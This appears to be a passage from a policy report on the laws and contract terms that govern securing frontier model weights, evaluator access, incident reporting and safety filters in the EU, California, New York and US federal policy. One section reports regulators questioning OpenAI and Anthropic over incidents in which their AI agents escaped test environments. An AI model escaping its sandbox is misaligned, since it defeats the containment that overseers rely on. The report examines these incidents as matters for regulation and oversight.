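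After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It can do this through an API, on hardware it provides, on the premises, or by publishing the weights.

Giving evaluators deeper access to a model creates more ways to steal it, and the Code mostly leaves developers to balance access against security. Developers must consider the security risks of deeper access and protect the evaluation accordingly. Evaluators need appropriate information security to qualify. The duty to give access doesn't override the rule on background checks, which covers employees and contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased weights. An evaluator would presumably need a check to work directly with those weights, but not to send questions over an API.

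A developer might reject a university group because of its weak security and find no other qualified evaluator. It can still release the model without the evaluation if it considers the risks acceptable, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty and explain the missing evaluation to the AI Office, which can then question the explanation.

Limits on outgoing data can also slow an evaluator's work. The Code suggests limiting output rates to make theft harder, without giving a number. Suppose an evaluator wants the model's score for every possible next token, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and each score takes up two bytes. Each token of an answer then produces 200 kilobytes of scores. For 1,000 answers of 200 tokens, the scores total 40 GB, which takes almost four days to send at one megabit per second, compared with about six seconds for the text of the answers. The evaluator could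 avoid most of the delay by analysing the scores on the developer's servers and sending out only the results.

Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluator's express permission. This rule helps keep test sets private, but it limits a control that Hurel and colleagues recommend, checking an evaluator's queries for suspicious patterns. The evaluator could let the developer record the number and timing of queries but not their contents. That would reveal a sudden surge in queries, but not a slow and careful attempt to reconstruct the model.

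The Code also protects evaluators who follow its rules when testing a model after release. The developer can't retaliate against them for their findings and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

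For companies that signed the Code, the European Commission says it will focus on whether they follow it. Models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025 have an extra year, until August 2027, before the Commission can enforce the rules against them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), which reported the requests on 26 August.

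According to Nemko Digital, a certification company, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give external evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, so a developer can't satisfy the Commission just by denying all outside access.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents escaped test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

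Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information. No fine under these rules had been announced by then.

The AI Office still depends heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims itself. Developers may also omit from their reports anything that national security law requires them to keep secret, so an American developer might be unable to tell the AI Office about copies of its weights in a classified laboratory.

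### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's *SB 53*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every "large frontier developer" to write, implement and publish a safety framework. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (Mayer Brown, 2025).

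The word "modification" makes this one of the few rules that explicitly protect the integrity of weights. It could apply to an intruder who alters the master copy or to a partner's employee who retrains a replica without permission. But developers choose their own security measures and can redact parts of the published framework to protect their security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. California doesn't prescribe specific measures such as encryption or a register.

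The duty falls on the developer, so a partner that stores weights isn't directly bound unless it is also a large frontier developer. "External parties" refers to those who might alter or transfer the weights, not those who must protect them. The wording isn't limited to the developer's own buildings, so a developer that shares unreleased weights would be wise to cover the partner's copy in its framework.

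All frontier developers, not only large ones, must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin (2025) and an analysis by the California State Assembly show that unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts as such an incident only if it leads to harm such as death or bodily injury. For example, this part of the definition doesn't cover an evaluator's employee selling a copy of the weights if nobody is known to have been hurt.

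The EU Code is stricter and normally requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers. It follows much of California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, a partner site's duty to protect its copy would come mainly from its contract with the developer.

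### US export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless anyone could download those weights. An exception for close allies would probably have covered a transfer to the UK's AISI. Singapore wasn't on the list of close allies, so sending the same weights to its AI Safety Institute would probably have required a licence.

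The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

Even after the withdrawal, general export rules and sanctions can prohibit sending unpublished technology to certain countries, organisations or weapons programmes. Before sending weights to a foreign institute, a developer needs to check who will receive them, what they will be used for, and whether a newer rule applies. The rules can also change after the transfer. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models didn't depend on the 2025 rule. A similar order could leave a foreign institute with weights that its staff are no longer allowed to use.

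### Testing under Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, required federal agencies to design a testing framework within 60 days. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order calls the framework voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, although the newsletter article *Held At The Door* describes the early access as a requirement.

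The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order covers the right subjects but doesn't set the rules themselves. For example, it doesn't specify how many officials may use a model, whether the government may receive the weights, or when the government must delete them. Detailed handling rules do not appear to be public.

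The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that there was still no public definition of a covered model or published criteria for trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposed that federally funded research centres assess models independently and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. These changes would help partners understand what security they need.

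The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers. It also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an agency leaked a developer's weights, the developer would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a signed agreement.

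### What a sharing agreement has to settle

Most of these rules bind only the developer, so the developer has to pass their requirements on to partner sites by contract. The following example terms, which are not taken from an existing agreement, would suit an institute that receives weights for testing.

| Subject | What the parties have to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Which tests, and whether fine-tuning is allowed | Chemistry and cybersecurity tests on release 31; fine-tuning only on the isolated machine |
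| Security level | Which attackers the site must withstand | Protection against criminal groups and insiders, checked before delivery |
| Staff | Who may have access, and who vets them | Eight named people, with background checks by the institute |
| Onward transfer | Whether contractors or other agencies may receive anything | None without written approval for each recipient |
| Audit | Who may inspect, when and at whose expense | One announced and one surprise inspection a year by a cleared auditor |
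| Incident notice | What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it | Suspected access by an outsider, within 24 hours |
| Deletion | When copies must go, and what counts as proof | All copies within 30 days of the final test, with a signed record for each device |
| Liability | Who pays after a leak, and up to what limit | The institute pays for losses caused by its negligence, up to an agreed sum |

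Onward transfer needs particular care because a partner's own employees rarely do all the work. A cloud host may use an outside company to repair its servers, and an evaluator may hire temporary staff. The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview went through a contractor's environment. If the agreement covers only the partner's employees, a contractor may be able to see the weights without having promised the developer anything.

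The agreement should give a partner less time to report an incident to the developer than the developer has to make its own report. The EU's five-day limit starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so the developer isn't automatically late if a partner waits two weeks to tell it. But during those two weeks, nobody cancels the thief's accounts or warns the other sites. A classified site may be forbidden to describe a break-in over ordinary channels. If so, the agreement should name someone at the developer with the right security clearance to receive the report.

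Deletion is difficult to complete and even harder to prove. If an institute keeps nightly backups for 30 days and deletes its working copy of the weights on 1 June, the previous night's backup survives until 30 June. The agreement should therefore exclude the weights from routine backups or require the institute to delete the backups that contain them. A signed certificate records someone's assurance that the weights were deleted, and an auditor can inspect every registered device, but neither can rule out a copy on an unregistered drive. If the weights were only ever decrypted inside an enclave, destroying every copy of the key gives better evidence.

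A nonprofit evaluator with a budget of $2 million a year couldn't repay the cost of training a frontier model even if it accepted full liability, so unlimited liability would mostly deter small evaluators. Insurance might cover part of the loss.

The agreement also has to protect the partner. An institute would want the developer to promise not to record the institute's test questions and to let the institute publish its results after a fixed period. After the White House request of September 2026, both sides would also want to agree on what happens to the work if a government stops the developer from sharing a new model.

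Published licences are a poor guide to these terms. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, limits some uses, excludes most of Meta's liability, and requires users to delete the model if they lose the licence for breaking its terms. It does not require any particular level of security, vetting or reporting of theft, which makes sense for weights that are already widely available.

Agreements for closed models are mostly secret. The full terms of CAISI's and AISI's agreements with developers do not appear to be public, nor do those for the Los Alamos installation or developers' contracts with cloud hosts. Anthropic publicly requires its hosts to have equivalent security, but the requirement doesn't specify who may audit them or what they owe after a leak. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help an intruder, such as machine locations, but harder to justify for ordinary terms such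 as deletion deadlines, which small evaluators could copy if they were public instead of negotiating from scratch.

Technical standards could provide some of this language. The EU Code lists RAND's study as an example of guidance developers can compare their security against. A contract could also require a site to meet part of the SL5 draft. Neither the study nor the draft is binding by itself.

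### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Items covered | Main duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models with systemic risk, especially unreleased weights | Protect weights and let qualified outsiders test models | The Commission's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| SB 53 | Frontier models, including unreleased weights | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents | California's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
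| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier models of large developers | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | New York authorities | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| January 2025 export rule, withdrawn | Closed weights above a training threshold | Get a licence for many exports | Commerce Department | None now; other export rules have their own penalties |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | None for developers; agencies design a voluntary framework | The NSA decides which models are covered | None |
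| Sharing agreement | Whatever the parties list | Whatever the parties agree | The developer, or an agreed auditor | Loss of access; damages, if the agreement allows them |

### Filters and hazardous data

These laws cover safety artifacts in much less detail than weights. The EU Code's rules on registers and encryption apply to the parameters of a "model", defined as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A small, separate filter model would normally fall outside that definition. The Code treats filters as one possible way to make a model safe and requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under attack. It has no rules for signing a filter, controlling who edits it or sending updates to partner sites.

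A developer might still have to report a stolen filter as a breach under the Code, because the Code's definition of stolen weights includes a model's "associated assets", a phrase it doesn't explain. The Californian wording on unauthorised modification covers weights but doesn't mention filters or block lists, so a developer could follow it and still let too many employees edit a block list.

The Code's limits on storing and analysing evaluators' data give private test questions some protection. None of these instruments has a comparable rule for hazard databases, although other laws cover some of their contents, such as classified nuclear information. Developers and partners therefore have to write their own terms for filters and hazardous data. For example, a cloud host could agree to install urgent filter updates within 24 hours, report which version it is running, and stop serving the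 model if the filter fails.
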